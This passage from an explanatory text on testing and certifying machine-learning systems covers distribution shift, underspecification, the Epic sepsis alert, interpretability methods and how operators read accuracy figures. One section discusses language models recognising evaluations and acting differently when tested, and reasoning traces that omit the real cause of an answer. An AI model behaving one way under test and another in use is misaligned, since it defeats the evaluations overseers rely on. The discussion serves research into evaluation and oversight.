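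Every model did worse. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

Chance cannot explain the drop in accuracy, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the old accuracies came back almost exactly. Overuse of the old test does not fit the results. Researchers had spent years adjusting models to score well on the same images, much as the engineer would inflate her result by running the test set again after each change. If that had caused the drop, the newest models, which had been adjusted the most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

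Small differences in how people had chosen the photographs therefore lowered accuracy by about eleven points. Nobody writing down a system's operating conditions would have counted these differences as a change in conditions.

However, the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong correlations for satellite images and wildlife photographs, which held across model designs, training set sizes and training times. A buyer can therefore often trust an old test to show which of two models is better, even when it overstates how good both are. The ranking is less useful to a certifier, who needs to know how accurate a model will be in use.

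Miller and colleagues found the correlation weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for a medical dataset of tissue slides. The correlation also doesn't reliably rank models with similar scores. The model that came first on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model that came fourth on the old test came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test.

These results are out of date as measurements of image recognition, because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. Some recent evidence from hospitals bears on whether the pattern holds for systems now in use.

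### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same held-out accuracy can behave quite differently in use. Suppose the collision alert receives the height gap twice, once from its own radar and once from the other aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts that aircraft's height. In the simulator, the two readings always agree, so training can determine only the sum of their weights. If the sum should be 1, weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 3 and −2 all give the correct gap, so the three networks score the same on every held-out encounter.

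Now a faulty transponder adds 300 m to its reading when the true gap is 100 m. The first network uses a gap of 100 m, the second 400 m, and the third 3 × 100 − 2 × 400 = −500 m. The random starting weights determine which network the engineer gets. The two inputs are identical in training, so the program changes both weights by the same amount, leaving the difference between them fixed.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then gave them stress tests, each aimed at a particular behaviour. The models' results on these tests diverged in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions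 from health records.

Some stress tests compare results for different groups of cases, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the whole test set, for instance by adding noise or using another instrument. The most specific kind alters one thing in a single example, for instance by adding 300 m to the transponder reading, and checks whether the output changes as it should.

Underspecification differs from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a false cue, like the imaginary network that treated level aircraft as harmless. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. Relying on the ink raises accuracy on held-out photographs from the same clinic, so training tends to produce the same fault every time. The transponder weights don't raise held-out accuracy, so one random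 seed may give a harmless network and the next a dangerous one.

It is hard to certify a training process instead of a finished network, because a network retrained with the same code and data has to go through the stress tests again, even if its test score is the same. But some of the equally accurate networks may behave well, so an engineer could train a dozen and keep one that passes, often without losing any accuracy.

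These results are compatible with the ones about ranking. Miller and colleagues looked at average accuracy across models with widely different scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared particular behaviours among models with almost the same scores.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment matters, but doctors often cannot tell at first who has it. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software keeps patients' records in more than half of US hospitals, released a model to warn doctors. It calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

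The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, which is much simpler than a neural network. Researchers complained that the model was opaque because it was proprietary, so their objection was to secrecy rather than complexity. Epic replied that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

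Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Researchers prefer AUC to accuracy for rare conditions because, if 7% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is right 93% of the time.

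*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, only 12% of which involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Patients had already received timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the cases it caught.

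Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more than the 67% of cases already missed. Changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

The difference came mostly from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and his colleagues left out scores from after an intervention, because a warning is no use to a doctor who has already acted. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, which used a different definition of sepsis.

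The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection, which is an example of shortcut learning. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that in a later study accuracy fell to 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on that study, suspected that some of the health data encoded clinicians' suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's accuracy before treatment or testing to a coin toss.

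The alert also performed poorly in two county emergency departments in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits and found that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each hospital can fit it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, without showing doctors the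 scores.

| Study | Version | Epic's own AUC | AUC in the study | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

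(The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the alert would catch 60% of cases.)

Epic's figures for the second version held up, and it beat the first version at all four sites and at every threshold. This fits the older finding that the ranking of models carries over well to new settings. It is also evidence against blaming opacity for the first version's failure. The first version was a weighted sum, which people could in principle have read, and it did worse than the second, a set of decision trees that nobody can usefully read. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

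A hospital can't choose a threshold from a good AUC alone, though. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be far off. The AUC also depends on which patients are included. In Dutta and colleagues' study, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and many of those patients would have been easy to tell from someone with sepsis.

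Measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tried three official definitions, which gave between 2,366 and 5,832 cases among the same patients and AUCs from 0.85 to 0.94. Accuracy also differs when measured per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction, the measure that applies when a nurse looks at a single score.

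These figures do not measure whether the alert saves lives. Epic told Becker's that several organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. A model with a mediocre AUC could still have such an effect if its alerts get a few patients treated sooner and its false alarms do little harm. Showing that the alert helps patients would take a trial like those for drugs, which Wong and colleagues did not set out to run in 2026.

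### Noticing unfamiliar cases

If a system could detect inputs unlike its training data, it could hand those cases to a person. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineering standards already call for monitoring a system while it runs, but in ordinary software the monitor checks for crashes and hardware faults. A monitor for a trained model has to predict when an answer is wrong even though the software and hardware are working normally.

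The simplest signal for a monitor to use is the model's own confidence, but Mohseni and colleagues warn that in deep networks it cannot guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. Part of the reason is that a ReLU network applies different linear formulas to different regions of its input, and the outermost formula continues beyond the training data. Suppose the collision network was trained only on distances up to 20 km, gives "silent" a score of zero at 20 km, and adds 1 to that score for each further 500 m. Software commonly turns a score *s* into a confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The network's confidence in "silent" is then 88% at 21 km and 99.995% at 25 km, although the engineer has no evidence about either distance.

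For a network with four inputs, she can add a plain rule that rejects distances above 20 km. A camera image has far too many numbers for such a rule. Detectors for images often compare the numbers in one of the network's later layers with those for the training images, and flag an image if they are far apart. This works only if the unfamiliar feature affects the numbers in that layer, and a network trained to tell cars from lorries may have discarded the feature by then.

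Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs produces mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs, it will flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 is correct. The detector would also do nothing about errors on ordinary inputs.

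The sepsis model has a simple safeguard of this type. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The 2026 study found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, met the criteria during that period. At Michigan, which had the highest share, the alert caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

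The other approach is to keep measuring accuracy after release. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study, which lasted about five and a half months, and detected no decline. With about 240 sepsis cases a week, chance alone would move the weekly AUC by nearly 0.03 either way, so a sudden collapse would show up quickly but a gradual decline would take longer to detect. The two smallest hospitals had about four cases a week between them, so a fault that affected only those two could go undetected for months.

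Monitoring also needs correct labels, and a system in use can change the labels it is judged against. The usual research definition of sepsis requires that a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that this could have inflated their results. They thought the effect was probably small, because all four sites had already used the first version and the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch to the new one. Mass General Brigham avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, but a hospital can do that only until it starts using them.

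### Models that can tell a test from real use

A silent trial runs the model on real patients' data, so its inputs are the same as in use. Testers of general-purpose language models usually have to write their own questions, which often look different from what users type. If a model's output depends on that difference, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

Systems other than trained models can also behave differently in tests than in use. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. But people had written that software, so an inspector with the code could have found the lines responsible.

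Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In 2024, while searching documents for a piece of information, Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus wrote that it might be undergoing a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions this case, along with a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, often correctly identified the purpose of tests of its alignment from their transcripts. Alignment tests check, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

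The ability to detect tests seems to grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when comparing models from several families, including versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) examined six more recent models with between 7 billion and 49 billion parameters and found that, in all six, the numbers computed in some layers differed between tests and real use.

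The August paper points out that earlier reports used different metrics, some for what a model represents internally and others for what it writes or does. Their results cannot simply be combined into a single rate of recognition. An internal difference may also have no effect on the model's answers. Judging whether a test result is trustworthy requires knowing how often the model's behaviour changes, and an internal signal alone doesn't establish that.

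Test results could be very misleading even if a model recognizes tests imperfectly. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of real requests of some kind, but never to a request that looks like a test, and 90% of the testers' requests look like tests. The testers will see dangerous answers only 0.1% of the time. They have a 74% chance of running 300 tests without seeing one, compared with about 5% if their requests were indistinguishable from real ones. If all their requests look like tests, they will never see a dangerous answer, no matter how many tests they run.

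Testers could reduce the problem by reusing requests from real users. That works for common requests, but most of the dangerous situations that worry testers are rare, so they would still have to invent those.

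## What looking inside a model adds

A model can be dangerous even if it is as accurate on new patients as its developers claim. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the kind of weighted sum that Epic used in its first sepsis model. The researchers still judged the network too risky to try on patients and chose the logistic regression.

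They did so because another method in their comparison, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that care, asthmatics are at much higher risk.

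### Why accuracy could not reveal the danger

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 5% will pass any test on hospital records, because the asthmatic patients in those records got intensive care. But if a hospital acts on the prediction and sends an asthmatic patient home, her risk is 20%.

The faulty model even has higher held-out accuracy than a corrected one, because changing it to predict 20% makes its predictions worse for the asthmatic patients in the test set. Caruana (2022), in the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, pointed out that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. A health insurer can use it unchanged to predict what happens to patients under the usual care, but a doctor can't use it to decide whom to admit. This is a failure of validation, because the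 model predicted the deaths in the records, which is what its developers had asked for.

The weighted sum had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight. They could have repaired the network as well, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients. But they worried about what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got special care, the network might recommend sending them home.

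The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original study. The model has a curve for each feature, such as age or temperature, and ten further terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. It adds up the scores from the curves and terms and converts the total into a probability. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these two other patterns in the 1990s. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, the old program had not learned a rule about chest pain.

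The curve for heart rate exposed a quirk in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had apparently entered zero for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was normal or unmeasured.

The readable model's AUC was 0.857 on 4,352 held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for the weighted sum and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many trees. In this case, the doctors would have lost no predictive performance by insisting on a model they could read.

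### Readable models from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this result is typical. In her view, developers working on decisions about health or liberty should build a readable model from the start instead of building an opaque one and trying to explain it. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful features.

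When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped much more than changing the method, because it led her team to errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. After they dealt with these problems, their most accurate models were simple ones.

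Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, with three rules that a program learned from data. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of the rules. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. However, the comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret.

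Rudin argues that simple models do so well because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large collection of such models probably includes a readable one that engineers can choose. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same abundance of equally accurate models as a hazard, since an engineer may end up with a bad one.

She is probably right about the collision alert, since it has four inputs, each with a clear meaning. She suggests that, for certain decisions, regulators could forbid an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists, or at least make developers report how accurate the readable methods are. Either rule would require the engineer to try a small decision tree on her 100,000 encounters before anyone accepted the 369-weight model.

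Images are harder because a single pixel has no meaning on its own, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains there. She thinks engineers can make such networks partly readable without losing accuracy. Her example is a bird classifier whose last stage compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that these classifiers are about as accurate as the networks they came from. But the earlier layers, which compute the similarities, are as opaque as before, so an inspector can see which parts the classifier matched but not why.

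A display of the matching parts may still be useful. Rudin cites Zech and colleagues, who noticed that their network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and referred to the X-ray machine. The display would make a mistake like this hard to miss.

Size is another obstacle to her proposal. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considers a strict definition of transparency that requires a person to be able to work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A very deep decision tree fails this test, and he argues it could be less transparent than a compact neural network. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview of the older literature, leaves open whether 100,000 hand-written rules are any clearer than a probabilistic network with 100,000 nodes. Caruana and colleagues had this problem with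 their second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, so they examined the top six for each of three patients.

Readers can draw false conclusions from even a short model if they treat its weights as facts about the world. In Lipton's example of a weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

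### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers prefer to keep the opaque model and add an explanation, often a simpler model that imitates its answers. Rudin objects that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. She concludes that people can't trust the opaque model either, but this goes too far. A held-out test measures that model's accuracy without using the explanation, so a poor explanation doesn't weaken the test's evidence.

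Her other, stronger objection is that an imitation can match a model's answers while reaching them in a different way. ProPublica reporters fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two could produce the same pattern. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly.

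For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that matter most to the answer. The basic method measures how much the network's score changes when each input changes slightly. For the two-unit network from the proof by hand, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the output near (0.5, 0.2) equals 2·x2. A small change in x1 has no effect there, and a small change in x2 changes the output by twice as much, so the map is (0, 2). Near (0.2, 0.5) the output equals x1 + x2, so the map is (1, 1).

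Maps of photographs made this way tend to be noisy, so researchers have invented variants that look cleaner. One of them, Guided BackProp, works backward from the output and discards any negative value it meets at a ReLU. In the small network, the second ReLU has an output weight of −1, so Guided BackProp ignores it and gives (1, 1) for both inputs. It would also give (1, 1) if that weight were −100, although the network would behave quite differently.

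Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether this happens in real networks. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the last, until every layer was random. At each step they drew the maps for the same photograph of a bird. The basic maps changed, as they should. The maps from Guided BackProp and a related method, Guided GradCAM, stayed the same and still outlined the bird after the network could no longer recognise it.

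Some other methods gave mixed results. They multiply the basic map by each pixel's brightness, so the bird's shape remained visible even though the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, had become random. Adebayo and colleagues also drew maps with an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. The results closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

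Later work has qualified these findings. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task had distorted the comparison, and on redesigned tasks Guided BackProp did as well as the basic method. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods that leave the basic calculation unmodified respond to random weights. Developers have also begun to run the check on their own maps, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents a new image classifier.

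Passing the check is only a minimum requirement. A map that depends on the network can still leave out what an inspector needs to know, because it shows which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin gives an example in which the maps of evidence for a husky and for a flute in the same photograph are nearly identical. A certifier who sees a bright outline around a pedestrian should therefore also ask for the map for a wrong answer.

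### Turning a network into a tree

The designers of ACAS Xu replaced a table with neural networks to save memory. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) instead replaced a neural network with a decision tree trained to imitate it, so that they could prove properties of the tree.

The VIPER method starts with a network that has learned to play a game. A program records the situations that come up and the network's move in each, and fits a decision tree to these examples. The tree then plays the game, and its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached. The program looks up what the network would do there, adds those examples and fits a new tree. After many rounds it keeps the best one. VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong move would do more harm, which keeps the trees small. To play the video game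 Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while a method without the weighting needed 7,967.

The tree was much faster to check than a network. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could alter each of five game situations before the tree changed its move, and each measurement took under three seconds. For a network trained on the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

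The researchers also wrote down the laws of motion for a simplified version of Pong and tried to prove that the player never loses. A decision tree with 31 nodes had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the prover found that the paddle could waver from side to side and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers looked up what the tree did in that situation, saw that one move was clearly bad, and added a node at the top to prevent it. The prover then showed that the corrected tree never loses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

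A controller that balances a pole on a cart had another fault that its perfect scores did not reveal, because they measured only whether the pole fell. The pole never fell, but neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since neither brought the pole back to its goal position.

The proofs apply to the tree and not to the network, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the tree. Imitating the network can also add faults. The tree had a weakness near the edge of the screen that the original network did not have, although Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had others. The tree may also be less accurate. For a simulated running animal, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 points and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%.

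A tree of that size is also no longer readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can always list the conditions that led a VIPER tree to a particular action, but cannot work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. The method needs meaningful inputs as well. The Pong tree received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the picture on the screen.

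### Taking a network apart

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to explain how a trained network works by uncovering the mechanisms inside it. If it succeeded completely, it would explain what each group of weights is for, which the verifier of the collision network did not know.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows how such an account could support a guarantee. The networks in the study had learned to pick out the largest number in a list. If the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists would prove how accurate it is, but this would be infeasible for lists of twenty numbers. If researchers have found that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it to the output,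 they can check these two steps separately. The first takes 4,096 checks, one for each ordered pair of numbers, and the second takes 64, one for each number. They must then show that the small influence of the other numbers can't change the answer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof. The method's advantage over saliency maps is that a wrong explanation can't make the network look better than it is. It only produces a useless guarantee, for example that the network is right at least 3% of the time.

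So far the method has worked only on toy models. The networks in the 2024 study had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of larger models, and the proofs gave no new insight into how the networks worked. The main obstacle is that each simplification leaves a small unexplained remainder. The proof has to assume the worst about each one, and the remainders add up. The guarantee also covers only accuracy on a stated range of data. A correct proof that the pneumonia network was accurate on hospital records would not have made it any safer for asthmatic patients.

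For larger models, researchers have found only partial signals, such as the internal differences reported in the August 2026 study of evaluation awareness. These signals can prompt further questions, but they fall far short of tracing a requirement to a part of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that the field still lacks good answers about which goals to pursue and how to judge success.

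Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read this text much more easily than the model's weights. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lipton makes a similar point about people, whose spoken explanations can be informative without showing how their brains reached a decision.

Testers can check written reasoning much as Adebayo and colleagues checked the maps, by changing something and looking for the effect. They could add a misleading hint to a question. If the model switches to the wrong answer that the hint suggests, but its written steps never mention the hint, the steps have left out the real reason. Testers would have to repeat such checks after every round of training, especially if developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, because the penalty could teach a model to write better-looking steps without changing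 what it does.

### Other routes to the same end

People usually want to understand a model to achieve some other goal. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) argues that interpretability can help to establish whether a system is fair, reliable or robust. In 2020, Maya Krishnan argued instead that these goals should come first and that developers should be free to use whatever tools reach them, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. In a passage quoted in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, she complains that the focus on interpretability ends up "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

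The pneumonia network supports her argument. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the network had learned the asthma rule, since the rule-learning program had. They could have checked without looking inside, by feeding the network each patient's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and seeing whether asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doing the same for all 46 features would probably have exposed the same problem with chest pain and lung disease. A doctor would still have to read through the results and recognise which ones made no medical sense, so this is arguably a way of making the model readable, but it works on any black box.

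In simplified Pong, the prover found the fault from a requirement and a list of equations, without anyone reading the tree. Reading it helped afterwards, when the researchers worked out what to change. That fits Wood's view that explanations mainly help designers and people who track down faults, and are much less useful to people who use a system in the field.

Krishnan's argument is weaker for images. An image has no list of 46 features to switch on and off, and testers would have to think of the word "portable" before they could cover it up. A saliency map that highlighted a corner of an X-ray, where there is no lung, could reveal a false cue they had not thought of, as long as the method that produced it responds to the network's weights.

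## How operators use accuracy figures

Crews using a trained model in the field usually have a manual, some training and perhaps one number, such as "98% accurate", but not the model's weights or a saliency map. That number is an average over a test set that rarely matches the crew's task. Crews can often work out a better figure, but only if the developer also gives them the results that went into the average.

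### From the test set to one night

Suppose a drone's camera system classifies vehicles as military or civilian. Testers show it 2,000 images, 1,900 taken by day and 100 at night. It gets 99% of the day images right and 80% of the night ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98%.

A crew on a night mission should expect 80% accuracy, or one wrong answer in five instead of one in fifty. If half the vehicles on a mission appear after dark, the crew should expect 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 80%, or 89.5%. In general, crews multiply the accuracy in each condition by the share of cases they will meet in that condition, and add the results. This calculation doesn't use the 98% figure. The 80% is much less certain than the 99% because it comes from only 100 images, so the true night accuracy could be anywhere between about 72% and 88%.

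### How many alarms are right

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and detectors of targets both give mostly false alarms when the thing they detect is rare. A detector's sensitivity is the share of real targets it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-targets it doesn't flag. The table shows the results of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 10,000 cases, first when half the cases are real targets and then when one in 100 is.

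| | Half are targets | One in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 5,000 | 100 |
| Real targets flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other cases | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Other cases flagged by mistake | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |

The detector is the same in both columns and gives the right answer in 95% of all cases. But a soldier who reads "95% accurate" as "95% of alarms are real" will be badly wrong in the second column, where five alarms in six are false. An alarm there is still useful because it raises the chance of a real target from 1% to 16%, which is a good reason to look again but not to fire.

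*Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations*, a 2024 article in The Strategist, asks whether 95% test accuracy is good enough for life-or-death decisions, a question nobody can answer without knowing which column they are in.

### When the recalculation is valid

Both calculations take error rates from the test and change only the mix of cases. They are valid if the system's error rate for each group of cases is the same on the mission as it was in the test. If the testers photographed a moonlit desert and the crew is flying over a wet town with street lights, the 80% figure is no more trustworthy than the 98% figure.

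The calculation for alarms works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and often they don't, because "other cases" is a mixture too. Suppose that half the other cases in the detector's test were empty fields, which it never flagged, and half were civilian lorries, of which it flagged 10%. The average is the 5% false-alarm rate in the table. On a road where all the other cases are lorries, the rate is 10%, and the share of alarms that are right falls from 16% to about 9%. The second Epic sepsis model had a similar problem, as it did worse among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that used it only on those patients could not have corrected for this by adjusting the share with sepsis in the calculation.

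The crew also has to know what share of vehicles are targets. If they know only that it is between one in 50 and one in 200, the share of the detector's alarms that are right could be anywhere from 28% to 9%. And if the testers never tried the detector in fog, the crew has no accuracy figure for fog to reweight.

### What a crew needs to know

The most useful thing a developer can add to the headline figure is a list of error rates by condition, with the number of test cases for each. A crew also needs to know which errors occur, such as missing military vehicles or flagging civilian ones, and it helps to know which objects the system confuses. The Strategist article suggests that a system trained to find soldiers might mistake a farmer digging a drainage ditch for a soldier digging a trench.

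A system's confidence score for each answer doesn't solve the problem, because calibration depends on the mix of cases just as accuracy does. A system that gave 98% confidence to each of the 2,000 vehicle images would be almost perfectly calibrated on the test set but badly overconfident at night.

The confidence a crew should place in an alarm also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are targets, and it gives an alarm with 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. If only one case in 100 is a target on the mission, the odds before any alarm are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the crew should divide the alarm's odds by 99. The result is 19 to 99, which is the 16% in the table. By the same calculation, 99% confidence becomes 50%, and 99.9% becomes about 91%. This correction assumes, as before, that targets and other cases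 each look as they did in the test.

Operators can check calibration in use by recording the confidence of each answer and whether it turned out to be right. Of 200 answers given with 90% confidence, about 180 should be right, give or take 8. If only 160 are right, the system is overconfident in those conditions. This check works for a radiologist who later gets a biopsy result, but it works poorly for a drone crew that never learns what was in the vehicle.

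Finally, the crew needs to know the limits of use, meaning the conditions in which the developer knows that the system fails or has no evidence that it works.

A model card is a short document, published with a model, that collects this information. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. It has entries for the intended use, the conditions that may affect performance, the test data, results broken down by those conditions, and warnings. Part of a card for the vehicle classifier might look like this:

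| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Drawing a drone crew's attention to possible military vehicles |
| Uses to avoid | Selecting targets without a person checking the image |
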